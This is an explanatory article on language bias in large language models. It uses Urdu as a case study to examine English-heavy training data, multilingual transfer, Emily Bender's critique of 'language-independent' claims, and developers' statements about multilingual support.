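# Language bias in large language models: English-centred training, claims of language independence, and users in the Global South

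## How language models learn languages, and why Urdu is a good test

Language bias in large language models is their tendency to work better in some languages, usually English, than in others, and to carry the habits of the favoured languages into the rest. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a neural network: a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. The same model can answer in dozens of languages, but whether the choice of language makes a difference depends on how the model learned those languages.

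### From raw text to an assistant

Developers start with pretraining. They gather an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in a passage and gives a probability to every token that might come next. After "She poured the tea into the", it might give "cup" a probability of 60% and "piano" almost none. The training software then calculates a penalty, called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. If that token was "cup", the loss is about 0.5. If the model had given "cup" only 1%, the loss would have been about 4.6. The software then adjusts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss, and repeats the process.

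The model learns grammar without being given rules, because grammar helps it predict the next word. It learns facts the same way. For example, "Islamabad is the capital of" is easier to complete with some geography stored in the parameters. But the model has to learn all of this from its training text, and a language that rarely appears there leads to few adjustments to the parameters.

A pretrained model continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions, as in an exam paper, instead of answering it. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first train it on examples of requests paired with good replies. Then they ask people to compare several replies to the same request, train a second model to predict which reply people will prefer, and adjust the assistant until its replies score well with that model. Some developers let another AI system do part of the judging.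 Either way, the examples are in particular languages and the preferences are those of particular people.

Researchers measure how well a model has learned a language with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with known answers. Accuracy is the share of items the model gets right. *UrBLiMP* (Adeeba, Dillon and colleagues, 2025) tests Urdu grammar with 5,696 pairs of sentences. The sentences in each pair differ in one small way that makes one acceptable and the other wrong, like "The cat sleeps" and "The cat sleep" in English. The model gets an item right if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability. Of the twenty models tested, Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters had the highest average accuracy, 94.73%.

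Such a score means little until it is compared with random guessing and with human agreement. Random guessing would score 50% on this test and about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options. The people who checked the Urdu items agreed with one another 96.1% of the time, so small differences between models scoring in the mid-nineties are not very informative. The score also measures only grammar, so a model can prefer the right verb ending and still be unable to answer questions about Pakistani tax law.

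### One model, many languages

Developers usually train one model on text in many languages, which they split into tokens from a single shared vocabulary. The mix is rarely even. Meta, for example, trained Llama 3 on text that was only 8% non-English.

A surprising amount of what a model learns in one language carries over to others. Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, studied an early Google model trained on Wikipedia in 104 languages. Its training data did not mark which language a sentence was in, or which sentences were translations of each other. The researchers trained it further on Urdu sentences with each word labelled as a noun, verb and so on, then had it label Hindi, which uses a different script. It labelled 91% of the Hindi words correctly without having seen any labelled Hindi, compared with 94% on Urdu itself.

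This is called transfer, where learning from one language helps in another. In the same tests, training on labelled English gave a score of only 49% on Japanese, and transfer worked best between languages with similar word order. Pires and colleagues hypothesised that items common to all languages, such as numbers and web addresses, lead the model to represent those languages in the same internal region, and that this brings their other words closer together too.

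Transfer also has a price, and the most thorough attempt to measure it is recent. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments. They began from a formula that researchers had worked out mostly on English:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training text. E is the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable, and the remaining letters are constants fitted to the data. A bigger model or more text lowers the loss, with diminishing returns. For a multilingual model, Longpre and colleagues replaced D with a weighted sum, in which text in the target language counts in full and text in every other language has a lower weight estimated from the data. If the weight on Hindi were 1, a page of Hindi would help an Urdu model as much as a page of Urdu, and if it were 0, it would not help at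 all. Text repeated during training also counts for less than new text.

They then scored pairs of languages directly. For each pair, they trained one model on d tokens of a single language (42 billion) and recorded its loss. They trained a second model on an even mix of that language and a partner, and counted the total tokens, b, it needed to reach the same loss. The transfer score is (2d − b)/d. A score of zero means the partner had no effect, a positive score means the model needed less text in the target language, and a negative score means it needed more. They measured 80 pairs this way and estimated the remaining scores in a grid of 38 languages.

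English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main comparison. A shared script mattered more than a shared language family. Pairs with the same script averaged −0.23, compared with −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. Urdu had strongly negative scores when paired with every other language considered.

This finding is compatible with the 2019 result because the two experiments tested different things. Pires and colleagues showed that a skill taught in Urdu can work in Hindi once a model has been trained on text in both. Longpre and colleagues found that training on text in another language could not replace training on Urdu text. The models in their grid had 2 billion parameters, while today's largest have trillions, and the problem is probably less severe in larger models. To cover four times as many languages without getting worse at any, a model in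 the same study needed to be only 1.4 times as large and to train on 2.74 times as much text in total, which is about a third less text per language.

### Speakers and text

A low-resource language is one with little usable digital text, labelled data or software, however many people speak it. About 11 million people in Europe speak Czech as their first language, and W3Techs, a firm that surveys the web, estimated in December 2025 that 1.0% of the ten million most popular websites were in Czech. Hindi has 611 million speakers and Bengali 274 million, but each accounted for less than 0.1% of those websites. In experiments by Longpre and colleagues, Hindi text ran short early enough that models had to train on the same pages many times, and their progress levelled off.

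Software for a language can be as scarce as text in it. Zeerak Ahmed, a designer who builds tools for written Urdu, complains in Aurora's *Urdu, Identity and AI* that Urdu lacked tools English users take for granted, such as a spell checker. Ahmed adds that Urdu publishers did not much miss one because they had copy editors.

The Global South usually means the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. The label is more economic than geographic, since it excludes Australia but includes India and Pakistan, which are both north of the equator. The languages spoken in these countries only partly overlap with low-resource languages. Spanish, spoken mostly in Latin America, is used on 6% of popular websites, while Basque, spoken in Spain and France, is used on less than 0.1%.

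### Urdu and its scripts

Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages, puts Urdu at 246 million speakers in 2026, the tenth most of any language. Of these, 168 million speak it as a second language and 78 million as a first language.

Pakistan accounts for much of that imbalance. Its 1973 constitution makes Urdu the national language, as Glottolog's *Spoken L1 Language* records, and schools teach it to everyone. Yet the Pakistan Bureau of Statistics' *7th Population & Housing Census 2023* records Urdu as the mother tongue of only 9.25% of the population, against 36.98% for Punjabi. So most Pakistanis would be using a second language even with a model that had perfect Urdu. English is also an official language and dominates the courts and the army. In India, the 2011 census counted 50.8 million Urdu speakers, and several states, including Uttar Pradesh and Bihar, give the language official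 status.

Urdu and Hindi are close enough in sound and grammar to pass for a single language, according to the University of Cambridge Language Centre's *Urdu*. They differ in formal vocabulary, where Urdu draws on Persian and Arabic and Hindi on Sanskrit. For example, the ordinary Urdu word for "language" is *zaban*, while formal Hindi usually uses *bhasha*. Their scripts also differ. Hindi is written from left to right in Devanagari, while Urdu is written from right to left in the Perso-Arabic alphabet, which adds letters for Persian and South Asian sounds to the Arabic ones. As a result, Urdu and Hindi speakers who converse easily may be unable to read each other's writing.

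This makes the pair useful for studying language models. Where a model does worse in Urdu than in Hindi, grammar is unlikely to be the reason, since the two languages share it. The remaining possible causes are the script, the formal vocabulary and the amount of text available. Sharing a script is associated with better transfer between languages, but Hindi, Urdu's closest relative, uses a different script, while Arabic, which shares Urdu's script, belongs to a different language family. Hindi's closeness to Urdu still affects what models write. *Multilingual in Name Only?* (2026) documents models inserting Devanagari characters in the middle of Urdu words.

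Pakistan prints Urdu in Nastaliq, a calligraphic style in which words slope down towards the left. Typed Urdu uses the same characters whatever the font, so the style makes no difference to a model processing text. Its history does matter, because Pakistani newspapers preferred handwritten pages to movable type until the late 1980s, and those pages survive only as images. The Aurora article lists software for digitising old Urdu texts among the things Pakistan was still waiting for.

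In messages and on social media, many people type Urdu in Latin letters, a form known as Roman Urdu. It has no standard spelling. *RUBERT* (2021), a paper on a model for Roman Urdu, gives the typical sentence *Abbas school main parhata hai* ("Abbas teaches in a school"), which includes the English word "school". *Main* means "in" here, but others spell that *mein* or *me*, and *main* is also a common spelling of the Urdu word for "I". *Evaluating Large Language Models on Urdu Idioms* (2025) reports that models translate idioms worse from Roman Urdu than from Urdu script, and attributes this to the lack of standard spelling. *Low-Resource Transliteration for Roman-Urdu and Urdu Using Transformer-Based Models* (2025) notes that there is little research on converting between the two scripts, though both are widely used.

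Another test by Pires and colleagues shows how much a change of letters can matter. After training on ordinary labelled Hindi and English, their model correctly labelled 87% of words in mixed Hindi-English text when the Hindi was in Devanagari, but 50% when the same Hindi words were in Latin letters.

### Three things English does not mark

Urdu puts the verb at the end of the sentence and words such as "to" after the noun, as the University of Manchester's *Language profiles in Manchester* notes. Other features require information that an English sentence does not contain.

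One is the marker *ne*. When a verb describes a completed action and has an object, the subject takes *ne*, and the verb agrees with the object instead of the subject. Adeeba and colleagues give this example:

*pahredar ne tamam majra raja ko sunaya*
(guard *ne* whole incident Raja to narrated)
"The guard narrated the whole incident to Raja."

In the Urdu for "the guard narrated the incident", the verb is *sunaya* because it agrees with *majra* ("incident"), which is masculine, and not with the guard. If he narrated a *kahani* ("story"), which is feminine, the verb would be *sunayi*. In the habitual, the marker *ne* after the subject disappears and the verb agrees with the guard. If the sentence keeps *ne* but marks the direct object with *ko*, the verb usually agrees with neither noun and takes the masculine singular form. The English "narrated" does not change for gender.

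Every Urdu noun is masculine or feminine, including the names of things, and many adjectives and verbs change to match. "Every statue is twenty feet tall" is *har mujasma bis fit ooncha hai*, with the masculine *ooncha* ("tall") rather than the feminine *oonchi*, because *mujasma* ("statue") is masculine. The verb in the sentence about Abbas would likewise become *parhati hai* if the teacher were a woman. Even "I teach" has two forms, so translating it into Urdu requires choosing the speaker's gender, which the English doesn't specify.

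Kinship words cause the same trouble, though they are a matter of vocabulary more than grammar. Urdu has no general word for "uncle". A mother's brother is *mamu*, a father's younger brother is *chacha*, and a father's elder brother is *taya*. The words for aunts and grandparents also depend on the side of the family. Someone translating "uncle" from English therefore has to know the family or guess. *Mere mamu Lahore mein rehte hain* is a correct translation of "My uncle lives in Lahore" only if the uncle is the mother's brother. The verb is plural to show respect, though there is only one uncle.

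A language-independent model would handle all this as well as it handles English. How close do today's models come in the quality of their answers, their internal processing and their assumptions about the user? How does the remaining gap disadvantage people who use them in Urdu and other languages of the Global South?

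## What it means to call a model language-independent

Researchers were using the phrase "language-independent" long before large language models, when each language still needed its own program. In the 2000s many people in natural language processing (NLP), the field of computer science that deals with human language, believed that a program without hand-written grammar rules could not favour any one language, and that giving it Urdu text instead of English would produce an Urdu program. The linguist Emily Bender objected in *Linguistically Naïve != Language Independent* (2009) that such programs often favour English, and developed the argument in *On Achieving and Evaluating Language-Independence in NLP* (2011).

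### Bender's standard

Researchers often wrote that their methods "apply" to other languages. Bender agreed that this was often true, since anyone could run the software on text in another language, but pointed out that the results could still be poor. The 2009 paper's standard is that a truly language-independent system works equally well across languages. The 2011 paper relaxes this to "equally (or nearly equally) well".

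Bender's first example was the n-gram model, which predicts the next word from the few words before it by counting. A three-word version estimates the probability of the word w after the words u and v like this:

P(w | u, v) = C(u v w) / C(u v)

C is the number of times a sequence occurs in the training text. The formula contains no grammatical rules, yet it suits English better than many other languages.

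N-gram models suit English partly because its words change form very little. "In my houses" is three common words in English but a single word, *evlerimde*, in Turkish. An n-gram model sees plenty of examples of "in" and "my" but few of *evlerimde*, and it has no way to connect that word with *ev* ("house"). Many ordinary Turkish word sequences therefore never appear in the training text and have a count of zero.

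The other reason is that English word order is fairly fixed, so words that depend on each other tend to stay close together. In the Urdu sentence about the guard, *pahredar ne tamam majra raja ko sunaya*, the ending of the verb *sunaya* depends on *majra* ("incident"). A three-word model predicts the verb from *raja ko* alone, so it cannot determine whether the ending should be masculine or feminine. If the speaker mentions the Raja first, *majra* comes right before the verb and the model can use it to predict the ending. Bender notes the counter-argument that order within phrases stays stable even in languages with free word order, which would make the problem smaller than it looks.

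Today's models take in long passages at once and no longer have this narrow window. But Bender's general point still applies: leaving grammar rules out of a design does not make it suit every language.

The second example is a program that Dasgupta and Ng published in 2007 to split words into meaningful parts, such as *walk* and *-ing*, without human-labelled examples. They meant it to be language-independent and tested it on English, Bengali, Turkish and Finnish, a more varied choice than most researchers made. On Turkish and Finnish it beat the best entries in a 2006 competition. Even so, it did better on English, with an F-score of 79.4, compared with 66.2 on Turkish and 66.5 on Finnish. The F-score combines the share of the program's cuts that were correct with the share of the correct cuts it found.

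Bender suspected that two assumptions in the program's design make it work less well for Turkish and Finnish, though she called this explanation speculation. The program finds endings by looking for words that also occur inside longer words. English text contains both *walk* and *walking*, so *-ing* is probably an ending. Turkish and Finnish verbs seldom appear without an ending, which leaves the program fewer pairs to learn from. The program also assumes that a root may change its spelling when an ending is added, as in *happy* and *happiness*, but that the ending itself stays the same. Turkish endings change to match the vowels of the root. The plural is *-ler* in *evler* ("houses") but *-lar* in *kitaplar* ("books"), and the program may treat these as two unrelated endings.

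Some tasks are harder in some languages, as Bender conceded. Programs that convert spelling into pronunciation do worse on English than on German, Dutch or French because English spelling is irregular. Learning the gender of each noun is harder in a language with more genders, or one where the sound of a word gives fewer clues. This is a problem for the standard, since a system with no bias could still score unevenly. Bender answered that developers should study the errors and ask whether the design relies on something true of English but false of the language with the lower score, rather than assume that difficulty explains the gap.

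Bender also asked developers to say which languages they had in mind. There were about 7,000 living languages at the time, 347 of them with more than a million speakers. A system can treat languages differently and still count as language-independent if it chooses its settings by language type, based on how much their words inflect, for example, but not if it has separate settings for each language on a fixed list.

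### English as the unnamed default

Few researchers tested their methods this way. Bender surveyed 217 papers from the 2008 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main one in the field, and the 2009 conference of its European chapter. More than three-quarters of them studied a single language or language pair. Only two tested on a varied set of languages that the developers had set aside while building the system. Sixteen of the ACL papers explicitly claimed language independence, and seven of those had tested more than one language. Bender's tables for the two conferences include one study of Urdu.

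At the European conference, 33 of the 45 papers that studied only English did not explicitly say so. Bender thought this came from treating English as representative of all languages, and that not naming it made the results look more general than they were. The 2011 paper therefore advises researchers to state the language they study, "even if it's English". The advice caught on in 2019, when four researchers independently named it after Bender, and it became known as the #BenderRule: always name the language you're working on. In an essay for The Gradient that year, Bender called this "the bare minimum". By 2022 about half of ACL papers followed the rule, according to a study by Ducel and colleagues cited in *A Benchmark and Evaluation of Automated Language of Study Extraction* (Gagnier and Kirubakaran, 2026).

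Stating that a study used English is easier than testing other languages. *Square One Bias in NLP* (2022) manually classified the 461 papers presented as talks at ACL 2021 and found that 69.4% evaluated only on English. The share was 90.5% for work on dialogue systems and 100% for sentiment analysis, which judges whether a text is positive or negative.

*Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues, 2026) classed 6,152 of 7,906 papers (78%) from conferences and review rounds in 2023 to 2025 as English-only. This share is higher than in the earlier count, but it doesn't show a rise, because the result depends heavily on the counting method. The paper used a language model to sort papers by their titles, abstracts and reviews, and the model counted a paper as English if it named no language but used well-known English tests. Two surveys of the same 2008 ACL conference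 put the share of English at 63% and 87%.

Barkhordar and colleagues also found unfair comments about the choice of language in 14.8% of reviews of papers on a single language other than English, and in 0.4% of reviews of English-only papers. The most common was that a paper had not shown that its results held in other languages, even though it had not claimed they would. These figures probably exaggerate the contrast, because the study counts a request for more languages as fair when a paper does not limit its scope, and papers that do not name English as the language studied often do not limit it. Still, researchers who study Korean are more likely to have to defend their choice of language than those who study English.

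### Four claims behind one phrase

Bender was writing about methods, which a developer would train afresh for each language. A large language model is a single trained system that covers many languages at once, so "language-independent" can now mean several things:

- The applicability claim: developers can run the method on any language, given text in it.
- The equal-performance claim: the system works equally, or nearly equally, well in every language it covers.
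- The shared-representation claim: inside the model, a meaning has a form that belongs to no single language.
- The cultural-neutrality claim: the model's answers do not carry the assumptions of one society into all languages.

A system can satisfy any of these and fail another. Pretraining satisfies the first, because predicting the next token works the same way in Urdu as in English. But a model pretrained on a billion pages of English and ten pages of Urdu could barely write an Urdu sentence, so the equal-performance claim would be false.

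A company could build forty separate models, one per language, that all perform equally well. Its service would satisfy the equal-performance claim, but the models would share nothing, and the service would not support a forty-first language. Under Bender's rule about fixed lists, this system is not language-independent either, however well it scores.

Researchers who called a model "language-agnostic" usually meant the shared-representation claim. A well-known example is LASER (Language-Agnostic SEntence Representations), which turns a sentence in any of 93 languages into a list of 1,024 numbers. Its developers trained two connected networks to translate. The encoder turns a sentence into the numbers, and the decoder writes a translation from them. The encoder gets no label for the language it is reading, which *Very Low Resource Sentence Alignment* (2022) explains is meant to make it learn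 language-independent representations. The decoder isn't given the source language either, so it needs numbers that mean the same thing whatever language they came from. *A Comparison of Architectures and Pretraining Methods for Contextualized Multilingual Word Embeddings* (2019) reports that sentences with similar meanings do get similar numbers across languages and scripts.

This did not make LASER equally good in every language. *Making Sentence Embeddings Robust to User-Generated Content* (2024) recounts that researchers working on its second version found that it represented low-resource languages poorly, so they trained further encoders for particular languages. In *Language-agnostic BERT Sentence Embedding* (2020), Google researchers made a similar claim for their own system, which covers 109 languages, and reported strong results even in some for which it had no explicit training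 data. Both systems match sentences by meaning and do not hold conversations. Whether large language models also store meanings in a shared form is a separate question.

A model can be fluent in a language without being culturally neutral. *Artificial intelligence needs to be trained on culturally diverse datasets*, an article in The Conversation, describes an example from 2023. Given a story about a couple who left a 4% tip at a restaurant in Madrid, ChatGPT suggested that they were frugal, short of money or unhappy with the service. It was applying the American custom of tipping 15 to 25%, though tipping is not required in Spain. By early 2024 ChatGPT was mentioning the cultural difference, so such assumptions can change, though it is unclear whether more training data or a specific fix was responsible.

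Tests of equal performance can easily miss errors like this one. In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) found that 56% of the test sets they audited, counting each set once per language, were translations from English. A translated question usually keeps its original setting.

Barkhordar and colleagues use "language-agnostic" in another sense, for papers that involve no human language, such as purely mathematical ones. This is the only sense in which independence from language is automatic.

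### What developers claim

OpenAI claims much less than language independence for its models. It tells developers that they are "optimized for English" but can understand and write a variety of languages because their training data was multilingual. OpenAI's *Is ChatGPT biased?* states that ChatGPT is "skewed towards Western views and performs best in English", and OpenAI has tested some of its steps against harmful content only in English.

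OpenAI's *How to change your language setting in ChatGPT* lists 59 languages for ChatGPT's menus, including Urdu, but the list doesn't show how well ChatGPT answers in them.

In documentation from before Gemini 4, Google states that all its Gemini models "can understand and respond" in more than a hundred languages, again including Urdu. It also advertises support for over 140 languages in Gemma 3, a smaller model that anyone can download. These are claims about coverage and, strictly, not among the four. They come closest to the applicability claim, but that covers any language, while Google's claims cover only the languages it lists. Google's list is also not evidence that Gemini works as well in Sindhi as in Spanish.

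Anthropic made a stronger claim than the other two but has since weakened it. In early 2025, its *Multilingual Support* claimed "consistent performance" across widely spoken languages such as English and Chinese and languages with fewer digital resources such as Swahili and Yoruba. That is close to claiming equal performance. In mid-2026 Anthropic was still claiming "consistent relative performance" across both groups. The current version, *Multilingual support*, drops that sentence. It describes Claude's performance as strong "relative to English" and warns that it "varies by language".

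Anthropic also states that Claude works in most languages that use standard Unicode, the common system for encoding the world's scripts. This is closer to an applicability claim than Google's list is. Anthropic publishes test scores for fourteen languages besides English, but not for Urdu. It recommends writing each language in its own script, though many people type Urdu in Latin letters. It also reminds developers that communicating well often takes cultural knowledge beyond translation, which suggests that it does not consider Claude culturally neutral.

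None of the three companies makes the shared-representation claim in these statements. "Multilingual" only means that a model handles many languages, and it would be unfair to criticise a company for failing to deliver more than it promised. Still, someone who finds Urdu on a list of supported languages can reasonably expect the model to be good at it.

### The argument against language independence

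The usual case against treating a multilingual model as language-independent has four premises, each open to an objection.

1. Most of the text that developers train models on is English. (The makers of the leading models do not publish their mixes, and they are free to include a larger share of other languages than the web does.)
2. Languages with less text get worse service. (Skills carry over from one language to another, and the gap may close as models improve: on one test, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 98.5% as well in Yoruba as in English, compared with 87.0% for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5.)
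3. A model absorbs the assumptions of the societies that wrote its text. (People in Lagos, Delhi and Karachi write in English too, and post-training can change which of the many assumptions in the text come out in the answers.)
4. Fluency in another language does not remove those assumptions. (A model becomes fluent in Urdu largely by training on what Urdu speakers wrote, so it may pick up their assumptions along with their grammar.)

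The conclusion is that a model that answers in many languages is not thereby language-independent.

These premises support two arguments. The first two premises count against equal performance, while the first, third and fourth count against cultural neutrality. Either argument can succeed without the other, so a company that closed the gap in test scores would still have to answer the second. Neither argument counts against the applicability claim, that the same training method works on any language, or the shared-representation claim, that a model stores "tea" and *chai* in the same way.

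The conclusion is also modest. It is only that a multilingual model is not necessarily language-independent, and a single badly served language would prove that. The size of the gaps, and whether they are shrinking, matters more to someone asking a question in Urdu. Both arguments start from the premise that training text is mostly English, which can be checked by counting the text in each language.

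## How unevenly the training text is spread across languages

Most developers start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the public web that anyone may download. Each crawl copies billions of pages, and Common Crawl publishes the share of pages in each language. According to its statistics page on Hugging Face, a program called CLD2, which recognises 160 languages, identifies up to three for each page, and the published share counts only the main one. The program runs only on ordinary web pages, so the shares exclude PDFs and scanned newspapers.

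### Shares of the web

Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026), in *M-GATE*, collected the shares of thirty languages in a crawl from March 2026, and the table below shows eight of them. The speaker numbers include second-language speakers. The last column is each language's share of pages divided by the share of the world's 8.3 billion people who speak it, so a ratio of 1 means a language is as common on the web as among people.

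| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of Common Crawl pages | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,500 | 41.06% | 2.3 |
| German | 135 | 5.98% | 3.7 |
| Spanish | 560 | 4.66% | 0.7 |
| Czech | 10 | 1.15% | 9.5 |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65% | 0.15 |
| Nepali | 32 | 0.053% | 0.14 |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049% | 0.05 |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038% | 8.5 |

The World Bank's August 2026 post *How well does AI speak your language?* gives English a slightly larger share, "nearly half of global URLs". This is closer to the 49.5% reported that month in W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*, which counts whole websites. Counts of sites and pages differ because some sites have far more pages than others. On either count, English has several times the share of any other language.

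Urdu is not among the thirty languages that Burkert and colleagues chose. Tamil and Nepali, two other South Asian languages, each account for about one page in 2,000. *www state of multilingualism*, from the Observatory of Linguistic and Cultural Diversity on the Internet (OBDILCI), estimates that Urdu accounts for 0.83% of all web pages and 0.20% of pages on the million most visited sites. Its estimates for English are 20.08% and 21.77%, about half its share of Common Crawl.

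The two sources disagree so much because the Observatory relies on indirect evidence instead of counting pages. *The method behind the unprecedented production of indicators* explains that the Observatory gave up on page counts after 2007, when search engines stopped reporting figures it could trust. It now combines evidence such as how many people in each country subscribe to a social network and which languages online translators support. A country with many people online can therefore raise the estimate for its language even if those people write mostly in another one.

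The Observatory's figures at least allow a comparison of English and Urdu on the same basis. About 18.1% of the world's people speak English and 3.0% speak Urdu, so the ratios for the whole web are:

English: 20.08 / 18.1 = 1.1
Urdu: 0.83 / 3.0 = 0.28

By this estimate, English has about four times as many pages per speaker as Urdu. On the most visited sites, the ratio is 1.2 for English and 0.07 for Urdu, an eighteenfold difference. If Urdu's share of Common Crawl were about the same as Tamil's, the difference there would be more than a hundredfold.

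The ratio measures how well the web serves a language's speakers, not how well a model can learn the language. Czech and Icelandic have higher ratios than English, but Common Crawl holds fewer pages in Icelandic than in Tamil, so a model has fewer Icelandic pages to train on. The ratio also treats all speakers as potential writers, although two-thirds of Urdu speakers learned it as a second language and many of them may publish in another language. Burkert and colleagues warn that Common Crawl's software probably undercounts pages in non-Latin scripts, and it is likely to miss Urdu typed in Latin letters as well.

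The mix of languages in Common Crawl also depends on which pages the crawler starts from. Since October 2024, Common Crawl has asked volunteers for addresses of good pages in languages other than English. By the time of its progress report, 67 people had supplied more than 4,700 addresses. The crawler follows links, so each address can lead to many pages, but the effort is very small next to the billions of pages in Common Crawl.

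### Why a model can be more English than the web

Developers extract the text from a web crawl, remove duplicates, discard pages that look like junk and decide how much of each language to keep. Oepen, Arefev and colleagues (2025), in *HPLT 3.0*, describe a public corpus of 30 trillion tokens in almost 200 languages, built from Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. English makes up 55% of it. The English share is 78% in FineWeb, a widely used corpus from Hugging Face, and 38% in Google's MADLAD-400.

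Because these corpora draw heavily on the same web, much of the difference between them comes from how they were built. For most languages, the HPLT 3.0 team removed near-identical pages across the entire collection, but for English, Russian and Chinese it removed them only within each crawl, to save computing time. The English total therefore includes near-identical pages from different crawls, and the 55% figure is probably somewhat too high.

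Developers have often trained their models on text that is much more heavily English than the web. Meta reported that 89.7% of the text it used for Llama 2, released in 2023, was English, compared with about 40% of Common Crawl documents. This left smaller shares for other languages, such as German, which makes up 6.4% of a sample of the web but made up only 0.2% of Llama 2's training text.

Training text probably favours English for several reasons. Filters for "high-quality" pages may favour English, and the books, scientific papers and computer code that developers add to web text are mostly in English too. Longpre and colleagues found that covering more languages takes a larger model and more text, so a developer with a fixed budget may prefer to spend it on English. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, point to the tests that developers try to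 do well on. Many are English tests of skills such as arithmetic, translated into other languages. Scores on these tests rise with the total amount of training, whatever its language, so a developer who wants a higher score has little reason to add text in a language such as Bengali.

Most companies do not publish the language mix of their training data, so Takase and Honda estimated it from the text that models generate. A pretrained model given only the marker that opens a document will write a new document, choosing each word with the probabilities it learned in training. If 3% of its training text was Spanish, it should therefore start writing in Spanish about 3% of the time. Takase and Honda had each model generate 100,000 sequences of 1,000 tokens, ran a language detector over them, and used the resulting proportions as an estimate of the training mix.

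They checked the method on Llama 2, whose real language mix was known, using Kendall's rank correlation, which measures how consistently the estimated and real rankings put each pair of languages in the same order. Identical orders score 1, unrelated orders about 0 and reversed orders −1. The smaller Llama 2 model scored 0.77 and a larger one 0.80, so roughly nine pairs in ten were in the same order. In a separate test with two random seeds, the larger model scored 0.70 and 0.71. Three other models whose developers had released the training text scored between 0.61 and 0.71.

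A rank correlation only tests the order of the languages, so a method could pass this check and still be wrong about how much English there was. The estimate of 92.3% English for Llama 3.1 gives some reassurance, because Meta reports that other languages made up 8% of Llama 3's training text.

| | English | Next largest language | All the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl sample | 43.0% | Russian, 9.8% | 47.2% |
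| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | 92.3% | Chinese, 2.6% | 5.1% |
| Gemma 3 (Google) | 74.9% | Spanish, 6.2% | 18.9% |
| Qwen 3 (Alibaba) | 73.4% | Chinese, 22.8% | 3.8% |
| Sarashina2.2 (Japan) | 73.7% | Japanese, 21.3% | 5.0% |
| LLM-jp-3 (Japan) | 63.4% | Japanese, 36.4% | 0.2% |

English made up a much larger share of each model's training text in the table than it does of the web, even for the two models that Japanese teams built largely for Japanese. Chinese and Japanese companies raised their own languages to between five and nine times their share of the web, mostly by reducing the share of languages other than English and their own. Russian is the second most common language in the Common Crawl sample but made up an estimated 0.6% of Qwen 3's training text. Urdu is grouped under "all the rest".

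Takase and Honda tested only small versions of these models, with about 2 to 8 billion parameters, and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can't be tested this way. The method also can't measure the shares of rare languages precisely. If Urdu made up 0.01% of a model's text, the 100,000 sequences would include about ten in Urdu on average, too few to tell that share from one half as large.

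### Sorting languages by their data

Page counts leave out labelled data, the examples that people have marked up for a particular task. In 2020 Pratik Joshi and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research India, sorted almost 2,500 languages by both kinds of resource. They measured unlabelled text by the number of Wikipedia pages in a language and labelled data by the number of datasets in two large catalogues. They then grouped the languages into six classes:

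- Class 0, the "Left-Behinds", has 2,191 languages with almost no data of either kind.
- Classes 1 and 2 have some text or a few labelled datasets.
- Class 3, the "Rising Stars", has a strong presence on the web but too little labelled data. Urdu is here.
- Class 4, the "Underdogs", has a great deal of text and less labelled data than the top class. Hindi is here.
- Class 5, the "Winners", has plenty of both. It contains seven languages, including English, Chinese and Arabic.

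Researchers still use these classes to describe how well-resourced a language is, but Wikipedia is a poor measure of how much text a language has. Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, is in the same class as Urdu largely because a computer program wrote millions of short Cebuano articles. Languages in the same class can also differ widely. Arabic and English are both "Winners", but Arabic makes up 0.65% of Common Crawl, about a sixtieth of the English share.

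Later schemes try to fix some of this. Burkert and colleagues sort their thirty languages into three tiers by combining the Common Crawl share with ratings of each language's official status and software support. They still had to use judgement, placing Korean and Arabic in the top tier although Czech and Indonesian have more pages, because the leading AI companies invest in Korean and Arabic directly. The Resource Abundance Notation, a 2026 proposal that Common Crawl describes, would have researchers use a standard form to state how much data a language has. That seems better than a class, which people keep citing after it goes out of date.

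### What the pages contain

A page labelled as Urdu in a corpus might be in another language, a bad translation, or a casino advertisement. Oepen and colleagues asked native or fluent speakers of 23 languages to read random samples from HPLT 3.0, about 350 documents per language on average. The speakers rarely found pages in the wrong language, but such pages could ruin a collection. They judged 66% to 75% of the "Bosnian" documents to be in another language, mostly Serbian. The detector had no category for Serbian in Latin letters, so it assigned those pages to the closest language it could identify.

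Collections for small languages with a large relative are the most likely to contain mislabelled text. In HPLT's collection for Awadhi, a language of northern India, 24% of the text segments tested as Awadhi and 65% as Hindi. In the Hindi collection, at most 4% of documents were in the wrong language. Pakistani Punjabi, which uses Urdu's script, is an obvious candidate for similar confusion with Urdu, though Urdu was not among the languages inspected. Language detectors are still a weak point generally, and Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026) is a new test of how well they work on web pages in 109 languages.

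Unnatural text is harder to measure. Oepen and colleagues asked readers to mark text as unnatural if it was boilerplate, very obvious machine translation or a word list written for search engines. Of two people who read the Czech sample, one marked 34% of it as unnatural and the other 1%. Any figure for machine-translated pages in a corpus is open to the same doubt.

The sources of the text also vary by language. In up to 25 of HPLT's smaller collections, more than half of the documents come from websites about the Bible, and for Bemba, a language of Zambia, the share rounds to 100%. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) traced state media articles in FineWeb-2, the part of FineWeb for languages other than English. They made up 5.3% of the Arabic pages, mostly from outlets under government control, and between 5% and 18% of the pages in several low-resource languages. China has a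 great deal of state media, but the share in Chinese was only 0.2% because there is so much other Chinese text. A model that learns a language from scripture and government news may write it well enough without having seen much of how people talk or argue in it.

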